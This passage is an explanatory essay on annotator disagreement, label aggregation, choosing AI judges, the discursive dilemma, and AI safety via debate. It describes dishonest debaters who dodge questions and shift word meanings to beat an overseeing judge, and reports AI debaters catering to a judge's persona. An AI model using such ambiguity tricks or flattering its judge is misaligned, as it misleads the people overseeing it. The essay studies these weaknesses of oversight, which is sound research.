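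Annotators initially gave the 500 items 878 different labels, or 1.76 per item. By the researchers' definition, 129 of these (15%) were errors, and removing them left 1.50 per item. Much of the variation therefore remained, even though the annotators had seen the arguments against their labels. Agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It reached 0.69 when the researchers kept only labels with an explanation that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. Part of this second rise is automatic, since removing labels that other annotators reject is bound to increase agreement.

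The study also shows that a label's popularity is a poor guide to whether it is an error. The researchers ranked the labels by how few of the 100 ChaosNLI annotators had chosen them. Of the 100 least popular, 35 were errors, compared with about 15 in a random selection. But the other 65 were labels that someone had chosen and, on reflection, still defended.

One weakness of this method is that it relies on annotators to admit their mistakes. Chew and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that how often annotators withdrew their own labels depended heavily on the annotator and hardly at all on the item, so annotators who are reluctant to withdraw labels appear to make fewer errors.

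### Separating items from people

Chew and colleagues wanted a general way to estimate how much each source contributes. They treat labelling as a form of measurement, like a survey or a psychological test. In their framework, the label that annotator i gives item j on occasion t depends on five things:

Y_ijt ~ f(μ_j + δ_ij, β_j, ρ_i, σ_ijt)

Here μ_j is the shared reading of the item, and δ_ij is how far this annotator's considered reading departs from it. The other terms are sources of error, with β_j for the item's difficulty, ρ_i for the annotator's general tendencies, and σ_ijt for momentary lapses. If δ_ij is always zero, there is one truth for everyone, and all disagreement is error. If it is large, annotators have different considered answers, and a single gold label misrepresents some of them.

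To find out which description fits VariErr better, they modelled the chance that one annotator (the reviewer) accepts an explanation written by another (the writer). Acceptance should depend mainly on the item if there is one shared truth, but more on the people if there are several, in which case particular pairs should also tend to accept each other's reasoning. The estimated variances were 1.16 for the reviewer, 0.94 for the item, 0.23 for the pairing and 0.02 for the writer.

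Chew and colleagues conclude that the data fit individual truths better, but these figures give only limited support for that. They describe individual truths as producing writer and pairing variances far above the item variance, whereas here both are far below it. The largest variance is between reviewers, and a strict reviewer may read a sentence as everyone else does and just expect a better explanation. Annotators also reviewed their own work, so some of the pairing variance may come from people favouring what they wrote. The researchers warn that pairs may agree because they share a bad shortcut or the same training, and that the pattern is evidence of several valid readings but not proof.

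*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that the four people differed consistently. The researchers trained a program to tell which of the four had produced a label and explanation. It was right 57% of the time from a single example, compared with 25% for guessing, and 96% of the time from the average of 50 examples. But the program could also use features of their writing, and people who write differently may still understand a sentence in the same way.

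Results also vary by task. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), annotators scored evaluations of AI systems in seven categories. In five of the seven, scores varied more between items than between annotators. For sensitive content, the standard deviation was 1.50 between items and 0.31 between annotators.

### A ceiling on accuracy

If people would label the same item differently, a system that gives one answer can't match all of them. Suppose it has to name the emotion in two comments. For the first, 90% of annotators would say anger and 10% disgust. For the second, 60% would say amusement and 40% annoyance. Each answer is compared with the label of one random annotator. The system does best by always naming the more common emotion, and it will still be wrong 10% of the time on the first comment and 40% on the second. Its average error cannot fall below 25%, so its accuracy cannot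 exceed 75%. In general:

lowest possible error on an item = 1 − largest annotator share

where the annotator share is the fraction of a stated group who would give a certain answer. If the system's actual error is 40%, then 25 of those 40 points are unavoidable and better training could remove only the other 15.

The highest possible score depends on the grading rule. If the majority view of the whole group counted as the correct answer, the same system could score 100% on the same comments.

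Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, applied this idea to GoEmotions, a dataset of short texts labelled for emotion. The true shares are unknown and have to be estimated from only about 3.4 annotators per item. With three annotators, the second comment above would get a unanimous label 28% of the time and appear to have no unavoidable error. The average estimate of its unavoidable error would be 24%, when the true figure is 40%. Annotators' mistakes raise the estimate instead, because they make people seem to disagree more than they do.

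Inoshita compared several ways of correcting for these problems. Estimates of the unavoidable share of one standard classifier's error ranged from 38% to 103%, though a share above 100% is impossible. Inoshita considers it safe to conclude only that at least about 33% of the error is unavoidable. Even this applies only to a particular group of annotators using particular instructions and categories.

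Disagreement among annotators limits how well a system can predict their answers, but not how often it can be right. If 40% of annotators, answering quickly, called 91 a prime number, a system that correctly said it is not (91 is 7 × 13) would score only 60% against a random annotator. If most annotators made this mistake, the system could raise its score by giving the wrong answer.

### Splits with an answer and agreement without one

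*The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) studies sentences such as "she began the book", where readers supply a missing activity, such as reading. Annotators disagreed about what followed from these sentences, although usually only one label was correct. The paper attributes the disagreement to the difficulty of imagining a scenario other than the first one that comes to mind, and therefore rejects treating it as useful information about the label.

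Annotators can also agree on a question that has no determinate answer. Everyone asked whether the eighty-year-old woman has any children may think of her son and say yes, but the question is underspecified, and someone organising a children's party might need the answer no. Students who learned from one textbook that viruses are not alive may all agree, even though the case is borderline. A group can also share a mistake, as the two annotators did when they accepted the argument about the $5 preprints after its writer had rejected it.

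A small group of annotators can agree by chance. If people are evenly divided between two answers, three annotators will all choose the same one a quarter of the time, and five will do so one time in sixteen. This may help explain why debaters in the study by Michael and colleagues found some marked answers arguable even though every annotator with unlimited time had chosen them. If only 70% of careful readers would choose the marked answer to each of a set of questions, a filter that requires three annotators to choose it would still let through about 34% of those questions.

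### Which patterns are evidence of indeterminacy

A close or unanimous vote among three or five annotators is therefore weak evidence about whether a question is indeterminate. A split that recurs in a second large group is stronger evidence of indeterminacy because it rules out carelessness as the cause, and it is stronger still if people keep their labels after reading the arguments against them.

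The best evidence that a question has more than one reasonable answer is that people on each side accept the other side's reasons. An annotator who chose "neutral" but agrees that the explanation for "entailment" makes sense is treating both as reasonable answers. In VariErr, 642 labels had an explanation that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. With 500 items and at most three labels each, at least 71 items must have had more than one such label. These items came from a set chosen for disagreement, so the proportion is weak evidence of how common this is among questions in general.

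When both sides stand by their own answer and reject the other's reasons, the question is contested and may well have a correct answer. Zhang and Çöltekin propose a way to find such items even with few annotators:

opposition index = 2 × min(low, high) × (1 − middle)

"Low", "middle" and "high" are the shares of annotators who choose each part of a rating scale. Six annotators who split evenly between "not offensive" and "offensive" give an index of 1. If one of five annotators chooses the low extreme, one chooses the high extreme and three choose the middle, the index is only 0.16. A high index shows two camps, but it doesn't show whether either is right.

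When some annotators are consistently stricter than others, the reason may only be that the instructions didn't specify a cutoff. The gap is therefore not good evidence that any particular item is indeterminate. If the cutoff is arbitrary, as with a vague term, specifying one will produce agreement without showing that the original question had an answer.

Gruber and colleagues warn of a circular argument in which people take disagreement as a sign that a task is subjective, then treat the disagreement as meaningful because the task is subjective. Annotators' explanations help avoid this circularity because they contain evidence about the question itself. If one annotator writes "I took 'children' to mean her offspring" and another "I took it to mean young people", the question has two readings. If both describe the same features of a virus and disagree only about whether it is alive, the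 word "alive" is vague. If one cites a fact the other did not know, the next step is to share that fact and ask the other annotator again.

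## How many judgements become one label

Most datasets don't include annotators' explanations, and later users often see only the gold label. Each way of combining labels relies on an assumption about why annotators differ and discards some information.

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) discusses a comment that people can reasonably label in two ways. (LLMs are large language models, the systems behind chatbots.) Annotators must decide whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may take "Cheesehead" as a fond name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers, a football team, and answer no. A Dutch annotator may know the word as a slur from the Second World War and answer yes. Suppose seven Americans and three Dutch people all label the comment this way, giving seven "no" labels and three "yes" labels.

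### Majority vote

The gold label under majority vote is "no". The case for majority voting depends on annotators making their mistakes independently. But the seven Americans agree because they know the same meaning of the word, so their labels are not seven independent pieces of evidence. Hiring another hundred Americans would make the majority larger but provide no evidence about the Dutch meaning.

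The vote also discards the margin, since the gold label would be the same if all ten had answered no. The label also depends on whom the dataset's builders hired. With seven Dutch annotators and three Americans, it would be "yes" without anyone having changed their mind.

### The Dawid and Skene model

Majority vote gives a careless annotator as much weight as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to weight people by their reliability without knowing the right answers. They were working on patient records, which contain measurement errors that nobody can check against the truth.

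Their model assumes that each item j has one true label, z_j, which nobody observes. A fraction p_c of all items have the true label c. Each annotator w has a table of error rates, e^w, in which the entry e^w[k, c] is the probability that this person answers k when the true label is c. Once the true label is fixed, annotators make their errors independently. If y_j^w is the label that annotator w gave to item j, then:

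Pr(z_j = c | all labels for j) ∝ p_c × ∏_w e^w[y_j^w, c]

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and ∏_w means that the error-table entries for all the annotators are multiplied together.

The difficulty is that the true labels would reveal the error rates, and the error rates would help to reveal the true labels, but both are unknown. The EM (expectation–maximisation) algorithm deals with this by alternating between them:

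1. Start with a rough probability for each item's true label, usually the share of annotators who chose it.
2. Treat those probabilities as correct and estimate p and every annotator's error rates from them (the M-step).
3. Put the new error rates into the formula and recalculate the probability of each true label (the E-step).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The method also needs the annotators' labels on other items. Suppose the same ten people labelled 100 comments and all agreed that 40 were derogatory and 40 were harmless. On the remaining 20, they split as they did on the Cheesehead comment, with the seven Americans answering no and the three Dutch annotators answering yes.

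At the start, each divided comment has a 30% probability of being derogatory. The 20 of them therefore count as 6 derogatory and 14 harmless comments, which makes 46 derogatory and 54 harmless comments in all. Each American answered no to all 20, so the M-step estimates that an American misses 6 out of 46 derogatory comments, or 13%. Each Dutch annotator answered yes to all 20, which gives a false-alarm rate of 14 out of 54, or 26%. The E-step then produces these odds for the Cheesehead comment:

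yes : no = 0.46 × (6/46)⁷ : 0.54 × (14/54)³ ≈ 1 : 32,000

A single round reduces the probability of "yes" from 30% to about 0.003%. In the next round, the Americans' estimated error rate falls almost to zero and the Dutch annotators' estimated false-alarm rate rises to a third. The algorithm converges on "harmless" with near certainty and rates the three Dutch annotators as unreliable, so their "yes" also counts for less on other comments.

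The same seven "no" labels and three "yes" labels can lead to the opposite result if the annotators are different. Suppose the seven press "no" for 80% of derogatory comments and 90% of harmless ones, so their answers carry almost no information, while the other three are right 95% of the time. If derogatory and harmless comments are equally common, the odds are about 3,000 to 1 in favour of "yes". When items do have one true label, accounting for each annotator's error rates in this way is a large improvement on majority vote.

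The model estimates a high error rate for the Dutch annotators because it can explain their "yes" only as a sign that the comment is derogatory or as an error. It cannot represent a comment that is derogatory to Dutch readers and friendly to American ones. As a result, a minority's estimated error rate rises as it applies its own reading more consistently.

The labels contain evidence that something is wrong. If the three Dutch annotators had each independently given false alarms on a third of the 60 supposedly harmless comments, all three would have flagged the same comment only about twice. They did so 20 times. A model with a third hidden category, for comments that Americans call harmless and Dutch people call derogatory, would fit the labels perfectly. But a user who sees only the standard model's final labels and error rates would have no reason to look for a third category.

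### Soft labels

A soft label keeps the proportions, here 70% "no" and 30% "yes". A system trained on soft labels learns to match them, commonly by minimising the cross-entropy:

loss = −Σ_k q_k log₂ p_k

where q_k is the share of annotators who chose option k and p_k is the probability the system gives it. The loss is lowest when the two match. A system that is 99% confident in "no" loses only about 0.01 against the gold label, but about 2.0 against the soft label, compared with 0.88 for a system that gives "no" a probability of 70%. Soft labels therefore discourage a confidence that the annotators as a group did not have.

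However, Guerdan and colleagues point out that training on soft labels assumes that the annotators resemble the people who will use the system, and that their labels contain no mistakes. If most users are Dutch, 30% is too low. If one of the three Dutch annotators pressed the wrong key, the system learns from that mistake too.

Soft labels also don't record which annotator gave which judgement. A dataset in which the same three people always dissent looks the same as one in which the dissenters change every time, so the proportions can't show whether there is a coherent minority. Soft labels also omit what each annotator thought of the option they rejected. The seven Americans may have considered "yes" absurd, or they may have found it reasonable and slightly preferred "no".

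### Forced choice and response sets

That last piece of information is missing because each annotator had to give exactly one label, even if several seemed reasonable. This is called forced choice. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) propose asking instead for a response set, which is all the options the annotator considers reasonable. For a yes-or-no question, the possible response sets are {Yes}, {No} and {Yes, No}.

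They describe the relation between the two kinds of data with an equation, which Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, an earlier version of the same paper, state as:

O = F(Eθ*)

It applies to one item at a time and is easiest to read from right to left:

- θ* (theta star) lists the share of annotators whose considered view is each response set, meaning the options they would consistently accept if they worked carefully. This is what the researchers want to know.
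- E is a table of errors. Each entry is the probability that an annotator reports a certain response set, given the one they would report if careful. Eθ* is therefore the mix of response sets that researchers would see if they asked for them.
- F is a table of forced choices. Each entry is the probability that an annotator picks a certain option, given their response set. Someone whose set is {Yes} always picks Yes, but someone whose set is {Yes, No} could pick either.
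- O lists the share of annotators who pick each option under forced choice, which is usually the only thing the data contain.

Suppose every annotator finds both Yes and No reasonable, nobody makes an error, and 90% pick Yes when forced to choose. With the response sets in the order {Yes}, {No}, {Yes, No}:

θ* = (0, 0, 1)

F = (1, 0, 0.9) for Yes and (0, 1, 0.1) for No

O = (0.9, 0.1)

Ninety percent of the annotators chose Yes, but every annotator would also have accepted No. They may have leaned towards Yes for a trivial reason, such as its position at the top of the screen. Majority vote then gives "Yes" and a soft label gives 90%, and from either one a reader would wrongly conclude that hardly anyone would defend No.

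Errors can add to the effect. If a fifth of these annotators overlook the case for No and would report only {Yes}, then Eθ* = (0.2, 0, 0.8), and the share picking Yes rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 92%.

Very different groups of people can produce the same forced choices. In each row of this table, people who accept both options pick Yes 90% of the time.

| Accept only Yes | Accept only No | Accept both | Pick Yes when forced | Would accept No |
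|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 45% | 5% | 50% | 90% | 55% |
| 90% | 10% | 0% | 90% | 10% |

Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if annotators make no errors, researchers can work out θ* from O only when the task is "fully specified", meaning it has a separate option for every possible response set. When the only options are Yes and No, forced choice gives one independent number, the share of annotators who pick Yes, but θ* contains two. Hiring more annotators would make the estimate of the 90% more precise but would not provide the second number.

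One remedy is to add a "Maybe" option and tell annotators to choose it whenever they find both answers reasonable. Without that instruction, an annotator might choose "Maybe" to mean "I don't know" rather than "both answers are reasonable".

### Scoring a system when several answers are reasonable

If a question has several reasonable answers, evaluators could count any of them as correct. Guerdan and colleagues (2024) define the valid response set as every answer that is correct on at least one reasonable interpretation of the task. For the Cheesehead comment, this set contains both yes and no. A system that labelled all 100 comments as the Dutch annotators did would score 80% against the majority's gold labels, but 100% if any answer in the valid response set counted as correct.

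In tests on simulated data, gold labels made systems look worse than they were, and the gap grew with the share of indeterminate items. This largely follows from the definition, because accepting further answers can only raise a score as long as the gold label is itself a reasonable answer.

Finding every reasonable answer to every item would be expensive, so they suggest estimating a range. Suppose a system matches the gold label on 80 of 100 items, and a spot check suggests that 20 items are indeterminate. Its true score is then between 80% and 100%, since all 20 mismatches might be reasonable answers to indeterminate items. If the evaluators know which items are indeterminate, and 12 of the mismatches are on items with only one correct answer, the upper limit falls to 88%.

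They suggest sorting items by how much annotators agree and treating those below some cutoff as indeterminate. If annotators have to choose one answer, that would miss the item on which 90% picked Yes and everyone accepted both answers. Counting any reasonable answer as correct may also be too generous for an actual user, because it gives full marks to a system that tells a Dutch reader the comment is harmless and an American reader that it is derogatory.

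### Choosing the wrong AI judge

Developers often use an AI judge, a language model that rates other systems' outputs, because people are slower and more expensive. They usually choose one by checking how well its ratings agree with annotators' gold labels. Anyone choosing an AI judge for debates could do the same.

Forced choice can make this check score the wrong model higher. On the item where every annotator accepts both answers, 90% pick Yes, so the gold label is Yes. An AI judge that also accepts both answers, but picks No when forced to choose, disagrees with the label. A judge that considers No unreasonable picks Yes and scores higher, even though no annotator shares its view of the item.

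To find out how much this matters, Guerdan and colleagues compared nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks, including whether a text was toxic, relevant or factually consistent with its source. They asked the models each question both as a forced choice and as a request for a response set. They then chose the best AI judge by various measures of agreement with annotators, and examined how well it could filter outputs (decide which to block) and estimate what share of outputs had some property, such as toxicity.

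Using response sets instead of forced choices can change which comments a filter blocks. Suppose 40% of annotators call a comment toxic when forced to choose, and 30% of those who chose "not toxic" would also accept "toxic". Then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 58% of annotators consider "toxic" reasonable. A filter with a 50% threshold would allow the comment if it used the forced choices, but block it if it used the response sets.

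AI judges chosen by standard forced-choice checks performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. The models differed greatly in how they answered when they found both answers reasonable. When a model rated a summary as not fluent, the estimated chance that it would also accept "fluent" ranged from 10% to 53%, depending on the model. On the same task, Guerdan and colleagues found that one forced-choice measure selected GPT-3.5 Turbo, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate.

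The study's main weakness is that it had no response sets from people, because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. The researchers instead assumed various rates at which annotators who picked the negative answer would also accept the positive one, within the range they had measured in the models. The 31% is the largest loss under those assumptions, and the typical loss for real annotators is unknown. When the assumed rate was below about 20% to 30%, the best forced-choice measure did nearly as well as response sets.

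That measure compares the annotators' distribution of answers (h) with the AI judge's (j):

KL(h, j) = Σ_k h_k log(h_k / j_k)

The KL divergence KL(h‖j) measures how far an AI judge's distribution of answers, j, is from the annotators' distribution, h. It penalises the judge heavily for giving almost no probability to an answer that many annotators chose. Guerdan and colleagues recommend it when only forced-choice ratings are available. They found that the reverse, KL(j‖h), gave worse results.

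Where possible, they recommend collecting both forced choices and response sets on a small part of the data to estimate F. In their experiments, using about 100 such pairs worked almost as well as knowing F exactly. But the experiments assumed that the chance of accepting the other answer was the same for every item in a task, which is unlikely with real annotators. People who pick "not toxic" for a borderline joke may often accept "toxic" too, while people who pick it for a weather report will not. A correction based on the average would underestimate how often people accept both answers for the joke and overestimate it for the weather report.

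The model also assumes that everyone with the same response set makes forced choices in the same way. This assumption fails if Dutch and American annotators both recognise the two meanings of "Cheesehead" but each choose the one they grew up with. Asking annotators for their response sets avoids both problems but takes them more effort.

### When majorities contradict themselves

So far, this section has treated each item separately. In a debate, however, the answer to the main question depends on the answers to smaller ones. Combining people's judgements on connected questions creates a problem that better labels cannot solve.

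In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) use an example from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, in which a court of three judges decides whether a defendant is liable. The defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract (P) and the defendant broke it (Q).

| | P: valid contract? | Q: breach? | P and Q: liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
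| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's views are consistent, but a majority finds that there was a contract, a majority finds that the defendant broke it, and a majority finds that the defendant is not liable. The defendant loses if the court votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from them, but wins if it votes directly on liability. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

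Majority votes on the premises can even conflict with a unanimous vote on the conclusion. In another of their examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to pay for a safety device. Each would agree only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each premise has the support of two employees, but each employee rejects a different one, so all three oppose giving up the rise.

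Majority voting produces this contradiction only when a group applies it separately to questions that bear on one another. When a group chooses between two options, majority voting is the only rule that works for every combination of votes, counts all voters equally, treats both options alike, and breaks a tie in favour of an option that gains a vote. Kenneth May proved this in 1952, and List and Pettit cited his theorem in a second paper, *Aggregating sets of judgments* (2004).

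### Debates that narrow to one subclaim

In many debate protocols, the judge rules on only part of the question. This works in the debate about counting primes because if the total is wrong, the count for some part must also be wrong. Majority verdicts lack this guarantee, because a majority can accept every part of an argument and still reject its conclusion.

Suppose Alice argues that the defendant is liable, and Bob has to challenge one of her two premises before the three judges in the table. Two of them agree with Bob that the defendant is not liable. But judges 1 and 3 vote against him if he challenges the contract, and judges 2 and 3 vote against him if he challenges the breach. Alice therefore wins either way, with an answer that most of the judges reject.

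A single AI judge can reproduce this pattern. If its developers trained it on gold labels decided by majority vote, and it learned them well, it will accept P, accept Q and reject "P and Q". Alice would win a debate that ends on either premise, even though the same judge would side with Bob if asked directly about liability.

Using one person as the judge removes the contradiction within a debate but not the disadvantage to Bob. Suppose one of the three judges, picked at random, decides each debate, and Bob must choose which premise to challenge without knowing who the judge is. Only judge 2 would side with him about the contract, and only judge 1 about the breach. He therefore wins a third of the time with either choice, although two of the three judges agree with him on the main question. If he knew who was judging, he could win two-thirds of the time by challenging the premise that judge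 doubts.

A single uncertain judge can also produce the pattern. A judge who is 70% confident in P and 70% confident in Q, and who considers them independent, should be 49% confident that both are true. If the protocol records confidence above 50% as "true" and below 50% as "false", this judge accepts each premise but rejects the conclusion.

The problem is worse for longer arguments. If an argument has ten steps, and a different tenth of the annotators rejects each one, every step has 90% support but nobody accepts the whole argument. A debate that tests only one step would make the whole argument look very secure.

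Whether narrowing leads to a wrong verdict depends on whether the question has a correct answer. Suppose it does, and each of three judges is right about each premise 80% of the time, independently. If both premises are true, voting on the premises gives the correct conclusion 80% of the time, compared with 70% for voting directly on the conclusion. If exactly one premise is false, the direct vote does slightly better (93% against 91%). So on a factual question, narrowing may well be an improvement, and Alice's win over a doubtful majority may be deserved.

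This defence doesn't work if the premises are themselves indeterminate. Suppose P is "this comment expresses contempt", Q is "its target is an ethnic group", and reasonable people differ about both. Then there may be no correct answer about the premises for the judges to find by voting, and the result depends on which question the protocol asks. A trainer could at least detect the conflict by asking the judges about the main question as well as the last subclaim, and recording when the answers are inconsistent.

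### An impossibility result and the ways around it

A cleverer voting rule would not solve the problem completely. List and Pettit prove that no rule does so under a few modest conditions. They assume a group of at least two people who judge at least P, Q, "P and Q" and the denial of "P and Q". Each person's judgements are complete (they accept every proposition or its denial), consistent, and closed under logic (they accept whatever follows from what they accept). The group's judgements should be complete, consistent and closed too. No rule can guarantee this while also meeting three conditions:

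- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of rational individual judgements.
- Anonymity: it does not matter who holds which judgements.
- Systematicity: the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on what its members think of that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

The court example shows why. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that only the number of supporters matters. P, Q and "not both P and Q" each have two supporters out of three, so the group must accept all of them or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction, and so is rejecting all three, because the group would then accept "P and Q" while denying P and denying Q.

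The result applies only to questions that are logically connected in certain ways. Dietrich and List (2009), in *Propositionwise judgment aggregation*, study which sets of propositions allow a group to judge each one separately under various requirements. If a debate's subclaims had no bearing on one another or on the main question, the majority judgements could not contradict one another, but the subclaims would also be useless as an argument.

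A group can avoid the contradiction by giving up one of the conditions. A court that votes on the premises and derives the conclusion gives up systematicity, because its verdict on liability no longer depends on what its members think about liability. Debates that narrow to a subclaim also give up systematicity, usually implicitly. Voting only on the conclusion also avoids the contradiction, but it leaves the group without agreed reasons for its verdict.

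Giving up anonymity could mean letting one person decide everything. That person's verdicts will be coherent, but on a contested question another judge may reach different ones.

*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) drops universal domain and shows that majority voting gives consistent results if the group's opinions have what List calls unidimensional alignment. Opinions are aligned if the people can stand in a line so that, for every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side and all those who reject it are on the other. With an odd number of people, the majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose views are consistent. The three judges cannot line up this way. Judge 2 alone rejects P, judge 1 alone rejects Q and judge 3 alone accepts "P and Q", so each would have to stand at an end, and a line has only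 two ends. Annotators who differ only in how strict they are would line up easily, but those who reject a conclusion for different reasons often would not.

The group can also give up completeness and accept a claim only if it has more than a simple majority. For an argument with m premises, requiring support of more than m/(m + 1) prevents a contradiction. Suppose every premise and the denial of the conclusion had that much support. Fewer than one person in m + 1 would reject any given one of these m + 1 claims, so at least one person would have to accept them all, which no consistent person can do. Two premises require more than two-thirds support, so the court would return no verdict on the contract, the breach or liability. Ten premises require about 91%, and few claims on contested questions will have that much support.

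## Unclear wording inside a debate

A debate that narrows to one subclaim can fail even when it has a single judge and its question has a correct answer. If a word changes meaning between premises, each premise may survive a challenge though the argument is bad.

*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes how researchers at OpenAI ran into this problem in the second half of 2019, when they had people play the part of AI debaters. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water.) Two debaters who understood the physics argued before a judge who didn't. One defended the correct answer honestly, while the other tried to win with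 a worse answer by any means. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate.

At first the debaters wrote freely, in turns of up to 350 characters. Even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not reliably pick the right answer, because the dishonest debater dodged questions or pretended not to understand them. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the density of the ice varied. The opponent stalled by asking what "varying" meant, then asked a new question.

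The researchers therefore structured the debates. In each round, both debaters support their position with two to four claims, using no more than 250 characters, and then object to parts of the other's argument. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and the judge decides the debate mainly on the final round. This made it harder to change the subject, but debaters could still change what their words meant.

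### Shifting between meanings

One dishonest debater, here called Alice, argued about an iceberg that contained an air bubble and floated in a tub. She said that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over.

Suppose the iceberg is 900 grams of ice around a 200-millilitre air bubble, and the whole bubble is below the waterline. The iceberg displaces 900 millilitres of water, so 700 millilitres of ice and 200 of air are below the surface. When water replaces the air, the iceberg sinks until 900 millilitres of ice are below the surface. The ice alone now displaces 900 millilitres instead of 700, but the total displacement is still 900, so no water spills.

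Alice's argument has a general form:

1. X is true.
2. If X is true, then Y is true.
3. Therefore Y is true.

Let X be "the iceberg's displacement increases" and Y be "the water spills over". X is true if it refers to the ice alone, but then it does not imply Y; if it refers to the ice and the air together, it would imply Y, but it is false. When Bob, the honest debater, challenges X, Alice says she meant the ice alone, and when he challenges the step from X to Y, she says she meant both. She can defend either step, much as she could before the three judges who disagreed about the contract, although here there is only one judge and the physics is not in doubt.

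The judge cannot rule against everyone who says something ambiguous, because in 250 characters the honest debater will be ambiguous too. Bob could point out that Alice used a word one way earlier and another way now, but Barnes and colleagues found that this did not work reliably, since the judge has to hold two parts of an unfamiliar argument in mind at once. Bob could also ask Alice what she means, which is enough if there are only two readings. But "the displacement due to the iceberg" can include or exclude the air in the ice, refer to the volume below the waterline or the effect of the iceberg's weight, and mean displacement of water, air, or both. Those choices alone allow a dozen readings, and clearing them all up may take more text than the judge can read.

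The same trick can spoil a debate about counting primes, where narrowing seemed safe. There are four primes up to 10, but Alice says there are five. She argues that three lie between 0 and 5 and two lie between 5 and 10. Whether those counts are right depends on whether "between" includes the endpoints.

| Endpoints included | Primes between 0 and 5 | Primes between 5 and 10 | Mistake in Alice's argument |
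|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2, 3, 5 | 5, 7 | Adding the counts includes 5 twice. |
| Upper only | 2, 3, 5 | 7 | The second count should be one. |
| Lower only | 2, 3 | 5, 7 | The first count should be two. |
| Neither | 2, 3 | 7 | Both counts are wrong, and 5 is left out. |

Every reading makes some step false, but Alice can escape by choosing a different reading for each step.

### Judging which answer is better

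OpenAI's researchers tried several remedies for unclear language. One was to have the judge decide which of two answers was better rather than which was true. Within a round, the judge decided whether the other side's objection made a claim more accurate and helpful.

Elizabeth Barnes explained the change in a 2021 interview with the AI safety podcaster Daniel Filan. She used the example of the claim that the King of France is bald. A judge who looks for the better answer can choose "France has no king" without deciding whether that claim is false. A hedged answer can also beat a confident one if the debater who gives it shows that the confidence is unjustified, although rewarding stated probabilities requires a separate scoring rule.

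This lets a debater give an answer that suits an indeterminate question. Asked whether viruses are alive, a debater can answer that they are a borderline case, explain why, and win. But the judge can pick that answer only if a debater offers it. If the experimenters assign "yes" to one side and "no" to the other, the judge has to choose between two poor answers.

"Better" also needs a standard. Barnes gave the example "Am I sitting still?" Someone in a chair is still in the everyday sense but is moving through space very fast, so the better answer depends on why they want to know. Filan, an Australian citizen who lives in the United States, used himself as an example. If someone asks whether he is Australian to find out where he lives, "yes" is true but unhelpful. In these cases the standard is how well the answer serves the asker's purpose, and a judge who knows that purpose can apply it.

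When values are disputed, people disagree about the standard for judging answers. Barnes acknowledged that debates over which answer is better soon turn to the judge's preferences and ethics. She recalled American student debates in which a team argued that a vote for its answer would make debating seem more fun, which would benefit students. Filan asked why judges could not simply choose the answer that better matches reality. Barnes replied that if moral appeals were banned, debate could not handle questions about what someone should do.

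That is a good reason to allow such appeals, but the result could then depend on who is judging. Two judges who weigh average income and help for refugees differently could both follow the instruction faithfully and reward opposite answers to the immigration question. Debaters would also have a reason to cater to the judge. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found in an experiment on subjective questions that AI models tended to defend positions that suited the judge's persona over those that matched their own prior beliefs.

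### Asking what the question means

Sometimes the unclear wording is in the original question. Barnes and colleagues wanted questions with one right answer that anyone who understood the problem would recognize. Several promising questions turned out to be underspecified. The researchers noticed this only when they tried to construct the dishonest argument and found a reasonable case for a different answer. They hoped to repair such questions by changing the set-up until only one answer was correct.

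The team later added a "question-definer", a person the debaters could ask what the question meant if doubts arose during a debate. This person did not see the debate, so they could not easily tailor a ruling to one side's argument. They could read other problems from the same set to learn which assumptions were usual, but could not see the answer to the problem under debate. The team wanted them to know about as much physics as the judge. It regarded arguments over definitions as mostly a by-product of the experiment and wanted to get them out of the way.

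Outside an experiment, the person who asked the question is the obvious choice to clarify what it means. That works well when the asker had one meaning in mind, as with the question about the eighty-year-old woman's children.

Having a question-definer rule on what a word means works less well when the asker had no definite meaning in mind. If it ruled that life requires a metabolism, "viruses are not alive" would easily win the debate, but the asker would receive a verdict on a narrower question than the one they asked. This is false determinacy, presenting one answer as correct when the question does not single one out. The system could avoid it by including the ruling in the verdict, as in "viruses are not alive if life requires a metabolism."

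When a question involves disputed values, the question-definer's ruling may decide the debate. Defining "beneficial" in the immigration question takes a side before anyone has argued for either policy. A question-definer also could not help the traveller choosing between Alaska and Bali, because clearer wording would not make that choice easier.

### Cross-examination

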